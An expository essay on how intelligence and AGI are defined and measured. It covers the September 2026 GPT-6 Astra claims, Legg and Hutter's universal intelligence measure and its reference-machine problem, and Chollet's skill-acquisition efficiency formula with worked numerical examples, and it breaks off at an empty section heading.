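# What intelligence and continual learning mean, and what a benchmark score shows about general intelligence

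## The question and the terms it needs

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that is general in some sense, rather than one that does a single job such as playing chess. Authors disagree about what "general" means, and in September 2026 the disagreement became hard to ignore. On September 3 OpenAI released a model named GPT-6 Astra. Its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. He also said "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Fried (2026) in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. Within a week Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which had supplied the chips for Astra's training, declared that AGI had arrived, as Revell reported in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026). Neither man named a definition, a test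 or a threshold, as AGI Society noted in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026). Researchers disagreed with them. Ben Goertzel and Joscha Bach, who had worked on AGI long before the companies took it up, told Musser what they thought was still missing, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*. In the same article Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, said AGI had arrived several years earlier.

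The term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) began as a protest against narrow research. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, recalls that around the turn of the century some researchers thought their field had become limited to single tasks, such as the chess of the Deep Blue program. They wanted to return to the older aim of a broadly capable machine. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, remembers the term as a put-down of everyone else's research. Mitchell says that common definitions of AGI later dropped the physical world because robots kept struggling with doorknobs and laundry. The definitions narrowed to cognitive tasks, and later to whatever a person can do at a computer with an internet connection.

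OpenAI's Charter, a statement of the company's principles, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, gives the company's definition differently, as systems that are generally smarter than humans. Brockman tied his claim that AGI had arrived to neither definition. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, he called AGI "blurry" and guessed that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold. That guess was more careful than the headlines. Someone can say that models will cross most people's differing thresholds at about the same time without choosing among them, but nobody can check such a statement without knowing what the thresholds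 are.

### Models, scores and what lies behind a score

In this field, a model is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from numbers set by a training procedure, called weights, and only a little from rules that a programmer wrote. The large language models behind products such as ChatGPT begin by learning to predict text. The model reads a passage and assigns a probability to each candidate for the next word. The training procedure compares these probabilities with the word that actually came next, then adjusts the weights slightly so that the model would give that word a higher probability after the same passage. It repeats this over an enormous quantity of text. Once training ends, developers normally leave the weights unchanged while people use the model.

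The context changes from one question to the next. It is the text and other input that the model can read when it answers, including the question, any attached documents, the developer's instructions, and whatever the model has written so far. A model can pick up a new colleague's name from the context and use it correctly without any change to its weights. Once that text is removed, the model no longer has the name unless the software around it has saved a note and supplies it again. Whether this counts as learning is disputed. The Stratechery interviewer suggested that AGI might require a model that keeps learning. Brockman replied that the choice between storing memories in the weights and writing them on a scratchpad is a detail, and that the real question is whether the system can learn from its user and adapt.

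A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. If a benchmark consists of fifty school algebra problems and a model solves 41 of them, its score of 82% describes how that model did on those problems under one set of conditions. But people usually want to know about the model's skill at algebra, or its reasoning, and nobody can observe either directly. Psychologists use the term "construct" for an unobserved trait that a test is designed to measure.

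Concluding from a score of 82% that a machine is "good at algebra" is therefore an inference, and it can be wrong even when the marking is perfect. For example, the training text may have contained the same problems with their answers. Mitchell worries more broadly about exams written for people, such as the bar exam, because a machine may be unable to do things that a person with the same score could do. Examiners can assume that human candidates have many abilities the exam doesn't test. Someone who can answer questions on contract law can almost certainly also read a client's letter and notice that the client is angry, but somebody has to check whether a machine can.

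Having a skill is also different from being able to acquire one. Suppose two people speak Portuguese equally well, but one grew up in Lisbon and the other started from nothing eight months ago. They would get the same mark on a conversation test, but most people would expect the second speaker to do better if both now had to learn Finnish. To assess this ability to learn, an examiner has to know what each speaker started with, or set them the new language and watch. One ability can be strong where the other is weak. Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, points out in the Scientific American article that young children are flexible, fast learners but poor long-term planners. A chess program that plays well but learns nothing after its release is the opposite case.

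The objections to Astra reflect this distinction. Bach's is about acquisition. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not need to consume the whole internet, and would learn much better than a human after reading far less. Goertzel's starts from performance. He had been using Astra and found that it only did things he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. Doing more tasks well might at least partly answer Goertzel's objection, but it would not answer Bach's if the system had needed just as much data to get there.

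### Level and breadth

Musser distinguishes a system's level of performance, or how well it does a task, from its breadth, or how many kinds of task it can do at all. Discussions of AGI tend to conflate the two. Musser's examples are a pocket calculator, which does arithmetic better than any human but can do nothing else, and the first large language models, which could attempt almost anything a user could put into words but did most of it badly.

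Agüera y Arcas bases his early date for AGI on breadth alone. He concedes that predicting the next word is a single task, like chess, but argues that a system cannot do it well without learning grammar and a good deal about the world. Once it has learned these, people can ask it to do an open-ended range of things. Generality therefore came with language, as he and Peter Norvig argued in a 2023 essay. Humans look like a counterexample because their general ability is separate from language. People who lose language through brain damage can still do mathematics, play chess and compose music. He answers that linguistic and reasoning abilities are not so cleanly separated in language models.

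That may well be right about language models. It also makes "AGI" a much weaker term than most people expect, because a barely articulate program would then qualify. Agüera y Arcas thinks the confusion lies in how others use the term, since many people who now speak of AGI mean what he would call superintelligence, a system well above the human level, or are asking whether the machine is conscious.

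*Levels of AGI*, a 2023 paper by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, proposed grading a system's performance separately from its generality. It defined six levels of performance, from "No AI" through "Emerging", "Competent", "Expert" and "Virtuoso" to "Superhuman", and distinguished narrow systems from general ones at each level. It rated the ChatGPT of that time as "emerging AGI", roughly equal to an unskilled human, or somewhat better, across a wide range of nonphysical tasks. Under this scheme, asking whether a system is AGI also requires asking at what level. According to the Scientific American article, the paper does not specify which tasks to test, how many tasks a system must handle to count as general, or how to establish the human skill levels for comparison. Morris described the choice of tasks as still an active area of research.

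### What seventy definitions have in common

The word "intelligence" was hard to define long before anyone used the term "artificial general intelligence". In 2007, the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter published *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, which gathers some seventy definitions from dictionaries, professional bodies, psychologists and AI researchers. The wording varied a great deal, but they found three recurring features. Intelligence belongs to an agent (anything that perceives and acts) as it interacts with an environment. It relates to the agent's success at some goal, and it depends on how well the agent can adapt to different goals and environments.

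Legg and Hutter then condensed the three into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." The sentence no longer mentions adaptation, but they thought it was implied, since an agent that cannot learn or adapt will not do well in a wide range of environments.

The implication is weaker than it seems, because two agents could succeed equally often over the same range, one by working things out on arrival and the other because its makers had already supplied what it needed. They would count as equally intelligent under the compressed sentence, and someone who considered the third feature essential would object. So the collection shows both where people's meanings overlap and where they differ. It also leaves open how wide the range has to be. Gopnik goes further and holds that there is no such thing as general intelligence, "artificial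 or natural", because different problems call for different abilities, some of which conflict.

### A map with two axes

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) sort definitions of AGI by two questions that Legg and Hutter's sentence leaves open. The first is whether a system can already do tasks or can learn to do them. The second is which tasks count, which could be anything at all, anything important, anything humans can do, or anything important that humans can do. In practice, the last of these usually means paid work.

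Three kinds of definition recur in the debate. A performance definition treats intelligence as what a system can already do over some range of tasks. OpenAI's Charter and *Levels of AGI* both give one. A learning definition treats it as how efficiently a system acquires skills that it lacks. François Chollet published one in 2019, together with the first of the tests now called ARC-AGI. A profile definition requires a system to be adequate in each of a list of cognitive abilities. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed one in 2025, with a well-educated adult as the standard.

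| Definition | Do or learn | Range of tasks | Family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter: achieving goals in a wide range of environments | Do | Anything computable | Performance |
| OpenAI's Charter: outperforming humans at most economically valuable work | Do | Important things humans do | Performance |
| Morris and colleagues: a wide range of tasks, graded by level | Do | Nonphysical things humans do | Performance |
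| Hendrycks and colleagues: the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult | Do | Cognitive things humans do | Profile |
| Chollet: efficiency in acquiring skills | Learn | A stated scope, with human-like intelligence as the main interest | Learning |
| Goldfeder and colleagues: learning to exceed humans at anything important | Learn | Anything important, including what humans cannot do | Learning |

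The profile definition sits beside the performance definitions on the map because it also concerns what a system can do now. It differs in how it combines abilities into an overall judgment, and the map has no axis for that. A system that is brilliant at mathematics but cannot remember anything overnight could still do well on a performance definition if strengths may offset weaknesses, but it would fail a profile definition that lists memory. The map also leaves out the level of human ability used for comparison. "Anything humans can do" could refer to an unskilled person, an educated adult or the best specialist alive. Goldfeder and colleagues mention another possible axis, from observable capability to subjective understanding, but leave it out because they see no falsifiable test for it.

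The map by Goldfeder and colleagues is not neutral, since they want to replace AGI with the goal in the table's last row. Part of their argument is that the human range of abilities is not general at all. For example, Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best chess player in history, loses to programs that are not especially hard to write. He is good at chess only by the standard of humans, who are bad at it. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a human brain could learn anything computable if it had enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains have little of any of these, so they can handle only a small fraction of possible problems. Hassabis and Musk are describing what a brain could learn under ideal conditions, while Goldfeder and colleagues are describing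 what brains achieve with limited resources. Either way, a definition that uses "what humans can do" as its reference point should give a reason for that choice.

The same paper claims that learning definitions have a practical advantage because they come with a built-in measure, the speed of adaptation to new tasks, whereas a performance definition would require testing an endless list of things. This advantage seems smaller than the paper suggests, because somebody still has to choose the new tasks, and a system may adapt quickly to puzzles but slowly to office work.

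On this map, the dispute of September 2026 looks less like a single disagreement. The Charter's criterion is work done, while Brockman described in his interview a system that learns and adapts, so even OpenAI's own statements fall on both sides of the first axis. Bach is on the learning side. Agüera y Arcas requires breadth but sets almost no requirement for level. Huang's post pointed to the rapid progress of OpenAI's models over four years, according to Free Press Journal's *'AGI Has Arrived'*, but the post gives too little detail to place him anywhere. Some of this may be a dispute over a word. Finding out how much requires knowing what "intelligence" and "learning" mean on each view, exactly enough that a system could fail to qualify. Two further questions are what a benchmark score, such as Astra's near-perfect result on the ARC-AGI-3 test, shows about any of the traits so defined,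 and how someone judging a system should weigh the definitions against one another if several survive.

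## Intelligence defined as success across many tasks

Legg and Hutter's one-sentence definition of intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Ranking two systems by this definition requires deciding which environments count and how much weight each one gets. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) specifies both with a formula. Later performance definitions limit the tasks to paid work or to things people can do, but anyone who applies them must still choose the tasks and their weights, and those choices often determine the result.

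### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter describe an agent and an environment that take turns. The agent chooses an action, and the environment responds with an observation and a reward, which is a number that measures how well the agent is doing. The agent tries to collect as much reward as it can. Different environments reward different things, so an examiner can set any goal by designing an environment that rewards it. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and keeps the coins if the guess is correct. The best policy with fair coins is to guess one head every time, but if the coins are biased, a good player eventually notices and changes the guess.

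The formula adds up an agent's success over all such environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.
- π is the agent, described only as a rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, described as a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward after each action.
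- E is the set of all environments that a computer program could describe and that never pay out more than 1 in total.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment, a number between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment. Mathematicians call it Kolmogorov complexity.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of program halves it.

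Because total reward is capped, Legg and Hutter do not have to choose a single rule for how much later rewards count. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to get 0.9 per round, while another explores for 80 rounds at an average of 0.2 and then gets 1.0 every round. After 100 rounds the first agent leads by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 rounds the second leads by 936 to 900. Which agent is better depends on the weight given to later rewards, and in Legg and Hutter's definition each environment sets that weight by how it spreads its rewards over time.

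Since E contains infinitely many environments, they cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter gave more weight to simple ones because of Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. IQ tests rely on this rule too. Asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, people answer 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers and continues with 58. An environment's weight depends on its complexity, which can differ from its difficulty. A complex environment that gives the full reward whatever the agent does is trivially easy, but its weight is tiny.

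Deep Blue scores very low on this measure because it gets a lot of reward in one fairly complex environment, chess, and almost none elsewhere. A crude learner that only keeps a table of which actions have led to reward would score higher. Legg and Hutter considered this the right result, because Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player if someone changed the rules of chess, whereas Deep Blue's programmers would have to rebuild it. They also thought a person's universal intelligence might not be that high compared with some machine learning algorithms, because much of the human brain deals with input from the human senses.

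### How the weights can reverse a ranking

The table shows the arithmetic for three environments whose shortest programs are 1, 2 and 3 bits long, though real environments would need far longer programs. A specialist earns the full reward in the first environment and nothing in the others, while a generalist earns half the reward in each. The table also gives the result on a second machine, where the program lengths are 3, 2 and 1 bits.

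| | Weight, machine A | Weight, machine B | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First environment | 1/2 | 1/8 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Second environment | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Third environment | 1/8 | 1/2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Universal intelligence, machine A | | | 0.5 | 0.4375 |
| Universal intelligence, machine B | | | 0.125 | 0.4375 |

On machine A, the specialist scores higher than the generalist, although it fails completely in two of the three environments. It succeeds in the environment with the shortest program, which has more weight than the other two together. On machine B, the same specialist scores only 0.125, while the same generalist still scores 0.4375.

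The reversal is possible because program length depends on the language. A job that takes one short command in one programming language may take pages in another. Legg and Hutter therefore measure K on a reference machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, but many such machines exist and the theory does not specify which one to use. The choice hardly matters for K alone, because any of these machines can imitate any other with a translation program. Switching machines lengthens the shortest programs by at most the length of the translator. But K is an exponent in the formula, so adding two bits cut the specialist's weight from 1/2 to 1/8, and adding twenty would cut it about a millionfold.

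Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that a different reference machine could change the ranking of agents, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the reference machines were kept simple. Leike and Hutter showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) how large the effect can be. They start with any agent that a computer could run, even one that does nothing. They then construct an environment that behaves normally as long as the player acts exactly as this agent would, and gives zero reward forever after the first deviation. Finally, they choose a reference machine on which this environment has a very short program. On that machine the best strategy is to copy the chosen agent, so that agent scores almost the maximum.

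Changing the reference machine can also turn a high score into a low one. AIXI, a theoretical agent defined by Hutter, gets the highest possible score on its own reference machine. It scores close to zero on a machine that gives most of the weight to an environment where AIXI's first move forfeits all later reward. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

The defence that nobody would choose such a contrived machine needs a principle for identifying natural machines. Leike and Hutter agree that their examples are unnatural, but they could not find such a principle. One could accept only machines with short translators to and from some standard machine, but then somebody has to choose the standard. A rigged machine can also be close to an ordinary one by this measure. If the agent abandons the prescribed behaviour only when it expects less than a thousandth of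 the maximum reward, a translator of about ten bits is enough to run ordinary programs on the rigged machine. Markus Müller tried in 2010 to identify natural machines by how easily each can simulate the others, and found that the calculation has no stable solution.

Legg and Hutter's expectation fits the generalist in the table, whose score stays the same because it does equally well everywhere. But no agent can do equally well across all of E, because whatever its first move is, some environment in E penalizes that move. How much the choice of machine can change an agent's score therefore depends on how uneven the agent's abilities are.

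Other critics reject the weighting itself. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports tying intelligence to good decisions in a wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. An agent that has to guess what world it is in may well be right to prefer simple explanations, but the claim that success in simple worlds should count for more needs a separate argument. That claim is easiest to defend if agents are more likely to be in simple worlds.

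### From the formula to a test

No general method can calculate K. Proving that a program is the shortest one for an environment requires ruling out every shorter program. Some of those never stop running, and no general procedure can tell which ones will eventually stop. Finding a short program puts an upper limit on K, but usually nobody can prove that no shorter one exists.

Legg and Hutter reply that they offered a definition rather than a test. They compare defining intelligence with defining randomness. Nobody can check a sequence of digits for every possible regularity, so statisticians check for many and accept the remaining doubt. If they defined "random" as passing a particular set of checks, someone could build a patterned sequence that passed them all. This is a good argument against defining intelligence as a high score on any fixed set of tasks.

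For a practical test, Legg and Hutter suggested generating random programs, running the agent in the environments those programs describe, and weighting each result by program length. Replacing K with a measure that also counts running time would make the calculation possible. Legg and Veness (2011) attempted this in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* and warned that building a practical test from the definition "is not straightforward". Any such test would measure only the reward an agent earns in a large sample of environments.

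The score does not depend on how the agent earns that reward. Legg and Hutter accept that a gigantic table of stored answers would count as highly intelligent if it worked in enough environments. Leike and Hutter prove that such a table can get arbitrarily close to the top score by storing what AIXI would do over enough time steps. Learning still affects the score indirectly, because an agent that is slow to work out its environment loses reward in the meantime.

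### The no-free-lunch argument

One argument that general intelligence is impossible also depends on how problems are weighted. It uses the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. According to the theorem, any two search methods perform equally well on average if every possible problem counts equally and neither method looks in the same place twice.

For example, each of three closed boxes may or may not contain a coin, which makes eight possible arrangements. Whichever box a searcher opens first, it contains a coin in four of the eight. If it is empty, each of the other boxes still contains a coin in half of the remaining arrangements. Across all eight arrangements, no search order or rule for choosing the next box is better than another.

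Goldfeder and colleagues use the theorem against any definition of AGI that covers everything computable, and they classify Legg and Hutter's as "not feasible". They make a similar argument about resources, that a system dividing a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks has almost none for each, so a system that concentrates on a few tasks will beat it.

Legg and Hutter had already answered the argument from the theorem in 2007. The theorem averages over all problems equally, but their formula does not. The real world doesn't present all possible problems equally often either. If people tend to leave coins in neighbouring boxes, a searcher who finds one in the left box will do better by opening the middle box next. Real problems are full of such regularities, since objects usually stay where someone left them and similar causes tend to have similar effects. Most of the problems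 in the theorem's average have no pattern that anyone could learn. The reply seems sufficient against the theorem as it stands. Legg and Hutter knew of no more general theorem that would limit what computable agents can achieve, though they allowed that one might exist.

The argument about energy requires that tasks have little in common, though not that they are weighted equally. Yet a child who learns to read can use that one skill in law, cooking and chemistry. The infinite number of tasks is also a smaller problem than it seems, because Legg and Hutter's formula gives nearly all the weight to a finite number of environments with short programs. Goldfeder and colleagues have a stronger case about the very top of each field, where a specialist with the same resources could probably do better, but one system could still be good at a great many things.

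Escaping the theorem still requires a view of which problems are likely or important, and one system can be better than another in general only relative to that view. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) accept this in *On the Measure of a Model*, defining a model's generality as its expected performance over a stated distribution of tasks, without appealing to a hidden trait called intelligence. They also point out that this average depends on which tasks the tester samples, and that two models can have the same average even if one fails only on trivial tasks and the other only on the hardest.

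To fix this, they plot success against difficulty and define generality as one divided by the spread of the curve. Taken literally, this formula gives a generality of about 1.22 to a model that solves everything up to difficulty 2 and nothing harder, but only about 0.43 to a model that solves everything up to difficulty 4. Because the more able model comes out as less general, the number is of little use without a separate measure of ability. The method also still requires someone to choose the tasks.

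### Paid work

One way to choose the tasks is to look at what people will pay for. Nils Nilsson, an AI researcher, proposed an employment test in 2005. As Goldfeder and colleagues quote him, a system with true human-level intelligence should be able to perform "the tasks for which humans get paid". Testers would give the machine jobs such as bookkeeping, bricklaying or nursing and see whether whoever pays for the work accepts the result. This has an advantage over an exam, because a job includes things the exam's writers didn't think to test.

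The test leaves out everything people do without pay, including raising their own children. Its list of tasks also changes with the economy. In the 1930s some people earned a living by doing arithmetic all day, and an electronic calculator would have passed that part of the test. Hardly anyone has such a job now, because machines do the arithmetic. When machines take over a task completely, it drops off the list, and later machines are tested only on the tasks that remain. A tester would therefore have to specify a date as well as a list of jobs.

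OpenAI's Charter also relies on paid work, but it requires "highly autonomous systems" that outperform humans at most of that work. A system that only helps a person do the work, or only matches human workers, would not qualify. The Charter does not say whether the system has to outperform the average worker or the best one. "Most" is even harder to interpret, because it could refer to hours or wages. Suppose an economy has 100 workers with equal hours. Forty do desk jobs at $50 an hour, and sixty clean, build and care for people at $20 an hour. A system that outperforms humans at every desk job but can do nothing physical covers 40% of the hours and 62.5% of the wages, so it is AGI if "most" refers to wages but not if it refers to hours.

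Goldfeder and colleagues' objection that the list of tasks is endless seems too strong when applied to the Charter's definition. The definition refers to "most" work, not all of it, so a tester could sample jobs as pollsters sample voters, after deciding whether to draw the sample by hours or by wages. The sample would have to consist of complete jobs. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, recommends testing separate mental abilities to explain why a system fails, and testing whole workflows to predict its economic effects. The Charter's definition is about work done, so high scores on the separate abilities would be only indirect evidence that a system meets it.

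Even a perfect result would not show what kind of system produced it. A company could meet the Charter's standard by putting a thousand narrow programs behind a single chat window. Legg and Hutter made the same point about IQ tests, on which a computer could do well using only specialised routines for IQ questions. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) summarises a related objection from François Chollet, that developers can produce skill by supplying enough training data. Someone who only wants to know what will happen to wages can ignore both objections, but they matter for predicting how the system will do at a job that nobody has invented yet.

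### Levels of performance and breadth

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, replaced the single threshold with a grid of performance and generality. According to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the performance levels above "Emerging" are "Competent" (at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults), "Expert" (at least the 90th), "Virtuoso" (at least the 99th) and "Superhuman" (better than everyone). Morris and colleagues judge a system by what it can do, regardless of how it works or whether anyone has put it to use. Under a strict employment test, by contrast, a machine would fail if the law barred it from practising medicine.

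The grid's two axes are not independent, because the measure of breadth depends on the performance level. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) quotes a definition of generality as "the range of tasks for which an AI system reaches a target performance threshold". Raising the threshold can therefore make the same system count as narrower. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) describes the Competent level of AGI as reaching the 50th percentile "across most tasks". The word "most" causes the same problem here as in the Charter.

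Suppose a tester chooses ten tasks, and a system reaches the 95th percentile of skilled adults on six of them, the 60th on two and the 20th on two. If "most" means more than half, the system is an Expert AGI. If it means nine in ten, the system is not even Competent. If the tester keeps to "more than half" but replaces two of the six strong tasks with two on which the system reaches only the 20th percentile, the same system drops from Expert to Competent. The desk-bound system from the wage example would benefit from this definition, because Morris and colleagues count only nonphysical tasks, which leaves the sixty cleaners, builders and carers out of the comparison.

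Ratings on the grid have varied in this way. According to Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, systems of about 2024 reached only "Emerging AGI". *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* reports that Morris and colleagues gave a rating of "Competent" narrow AI, and no level of AGI. A model that writes competent essays but is poor at much else could get either rating, depending on whether one grades the essays or the whole range of tasks. We can't infer from either rating where a model of 2026 belongs. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of criteria for such systems, reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also object to treating generality as all or nothing and propose five degrees of breadth instead. Those degrees would describe the essay-writing model better, but we would still have to decide which tasks to count.

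Burnell and colleagues, whose paper follows up the grid, try to settle which tasks to include by drawing them from ten mental faculties that psychologists and neuroscientists have studied. They think existing benchmarks are insufficient, because there are large gaps in areas such as attention, learning and social cognition, and because developers may have trained their models on public questions. They also propose comparing machines with a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school, rather than with skilled adults. For example, a machine with poor Japanese translates it better than the median adult in most countries, who cannot read it, but far worse than the median translator. Both Google DeepMind papers measure machines against human ability, although Legg, an author of both, wanted a measure in 2007 that made no reference to humans.

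Basing the tasks on human faculties narrows the choice but doesn't make it neutral. Wang (2022), in *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that any selection of test problems biases the result, so each test can add evidence but never settle the matter. Morris and colleagues expect a general system to perform "metacognitive" tasks, which include learning new skills. But if a system only has to reach the threshold on most tasks, it could fail the metacognitive ones and still qualify as AGI. Someone who thinks intelligence consists of learning would not accept that result, no matter how many other tasks the system could perform.

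## Intelligence defined as efficient learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) turned the learning definition of intelligence into a formula. He defines a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency" over a stated range of tasks. A system counts as more intelligent if it reaches the same skill with less initial knowledge and less practice, or if it copes with tests that differ more from what it practised.

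### How a designer can buy skill

Skill is usually a sign of intelligence in humans. A strong chess player had to learn the game, and the ability she used to learn it would have let her learn many other things. Chollet argues that the same inference from skill to intelligence fails for machines, because designers can make a machine skilled by writing their own knowledge into it, as Deep Blue's designers did, or by giving it more training data. He calls this "buying" skill. With unlimited knowledge or data, a designer could reach any level of performance on a fixed task without making the system any better at handling new ones.

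His extreme case is a lookup table. A program stores game positions with a good move for each, and in a new position it plays the move stored for the most similar one. The designers can run the game as often as they like, so they keep adding positions until one is always close enough. The program then plays very well because it encounters fewer unfamiliar positions, though it handles those no better than it did with a small table.

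OpenAI Five, a program that played the video game Dota 2, is a less extreme case. It practised for the equivalent of 45,000 years and beat top players. Within days of its public release, players who were not champions had found ways to beat it reliably. It also played only a restricted version of the game, with 16 characters instead of more than 100.

Chollet distinguishes the process of intelligence from its product. The engineers who worked out how to write a chess program displayed intelligence, and the program is the product of their work. He says people confuse the two when they complain that critics of AI move the goalposts by no longer calling a task intelligent once a machine can do it. If he is right, the only task that could prove a machine is intelligent is learning many unfamiliar tasks.

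The argument shows that skill at a known task is weak evidence of intelligence. It doesn't rule out that a skilled machine is intelligent, and Chollet accepts that a trained machine may be. Training a machine to be skilled also takes more data as the range of situations grows. He cites a finding that 30 million examples were not enough to teach a model to drive by imitation alone. Good results on a wide range of tasks that the designers did not know in advance are therefore better evidence of intelligence than winning one game. Chollet also judged in 2019 that the deep learning systems of the time generalised much as the lookup table does, but he left open that later ones might do better.

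### Chollet's formula

The formula covers the case where a system has to reach a pass mark on each task:

I(IS, scope) = Avg [ ω_T · θ_T · Σ ( P_C · GD / (P + E) ) ]

The average covers every task T in the scope, and the sum covers every curriculum C that brings the system up to the pass mark.

- IS is the intelligent system, and the scope is the set of tasks that count. Chollet thinks an examiner always has to choose a scope, and he recommends tasks that matter to humans.
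- θ_T is the pass mark for a task, and ω_T is the value that the examiner places on reaching it.
- C is a curriculum, the full sequence of situations, responses and feedback during training. P_C is its probability. A system that passes only after some curricula gets less credit, because the probabilities of those curricula add up to less than 1.
- GD is generalisation difficulty, the share of the solution that neither the initial system nor the simplest perfect response to the training supplies.
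- P stands for priors, the share of the solution that the system contains before training.
- E stands for experience, the relevant and new information that the system receives in training, divided by the length of the solution.

Chollet measures the last three with Kolmogorov complexity, which he writes as H and Legg and Hutter wrote as K. H(a | b) is the length of the shortest program that produces a when it has b to work from. Sol is the shortest program that reaches the pass mark, TrainSol is the shortest one that responds perfectly throughout training, and IS₀ is the system before training. Then:

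GD = H(Sol | TrainSol, IS₀) / H(Sol)

P = [ H(Sol) − H(Sol | IS₀) ] / H(Sol)

E = Σ [ H(Sol | IS_t) − H(Sol | IS_t, data_t) ] / H(Sol), summed over every training step t

Each step adds to E the amount that an ideal learner in the system's position could have learned from it. Noise and lessons the system has already learned therefore add nothing, but a lesson it failed to learn counts again each time it appears.

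Generalisation difficulty is higher when the simplest rule that fits the training examples is not enough for the test. Suppose a system learns that −0.75 is labelled "no" and 0.15 is labelled "yes". The shortest rule that fits both is "yes if above zero", which fails if the test includes −0.1 and the correct label is "yes". A program that stored both examples and copied the label of the nearest one would label −0.1 correctly, but it would be longer. Chollet concludes that the simplest rule for past data may leave out information needed for future cases. He gives more credit for tasks with higher generalisation difficulty, whereas Legg and Hutter gave extra weight to simple environments.

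### Two learners with the same score

Suppose the shortest solution to a task is 1,000 bits long, and two systems each start with 100 bits of it. Each of ten lessons supplies another 90 bits, and the course goes through all ten lessons ten times. The fast learner learns each lesson the first time it appears, and the slow learner only the tenth time. Both pass the test with the same score, but the fast learner needs 900 bits of experience and the slow one needs 9,000.

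Suppose 500 of the 1,000 bits count towards generalisation difficulty, and the pass mark, the value of the task and the probability of the curriculum are all 1. The fast learner's intelligence on this task is 0.5 / (0.1 + 0.9), or 0.5. The slow learner's is 0.5 / (0.1 + 9), or about 0.055. The slow learner has ten times the experience, but its measured intelligence is only about nine times lower because the denominator also includes priors, which are the same for both systems.

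Two more systems in the table pass the same test. One learns exactly like the fast learner, but its designers have built in the content of five lessons, which also cuts its generalisation difficulty to 0.2. The other contains the whole solution from the start.

| System | Lessons needed | Priors | Experience | Generalisation difficulty | Measured intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast learner | 10 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
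| Slow learner | 100 | 0.1 | 9 | 0.5 | 0.055 |
| Fast learner with a head start | 5 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Complete system | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The head start lowers the result from 0.5 to 0.2, although the system learns from its lessons just as well as before. Its priors rise by as much as its experience falls, so the denominator stays the same. Only the numerator falls, because less of the task is new to the system.

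### What nobody can calculate

Nobody can calculate generalisation difficulty, priors or experience for a real model. All three depend on Kolmogorov complexity, which no general method can compute, and on the shortest program that solves the task, which nobody knows for tasks such as translating a novel or folding a shirt. Calculating a large language model's priors would also require knowing how much of that program its weights already contain. Nobody can calculate the probability of each curriculum either, because it covers every course of training that might have succeeded, and the value of a task is a matter of judgement.

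Examiners can measure scores and count training examples, but Chollet calls it impractical to quantify priors in full. He therefore recommends comparing only systems with similar priors, on the same tasks and with the same pass mark. In such a comparison, the system that needs less experience is more intelligent. For comparisons with humans, he proposes tasks that rely only on knowledge infants seem to have, such as some elementary counting and geometry and the facts that objects persist and agents pursue goals. He designed the first ARC test this way.

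An examiner also has to decide which part of a machine counts as the intelligent system. Chollet separates the system from the "skill program" that it produces. In his example, the system is the procedure that trains a game-playing network, and the skill program is the trained network. By analogy, a language model with fixed weights would be a skill program, and any intelligence would belong to its training procedure. But a model that works out a new puzzle from examples in its context is also turning information into skill, so an examiner could treat the model as the system and the context as its curriculum. The two choices could give very different results, because the trained model starts with far more knowledge of the world than the training procedure does.

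### Adaptation under pressure

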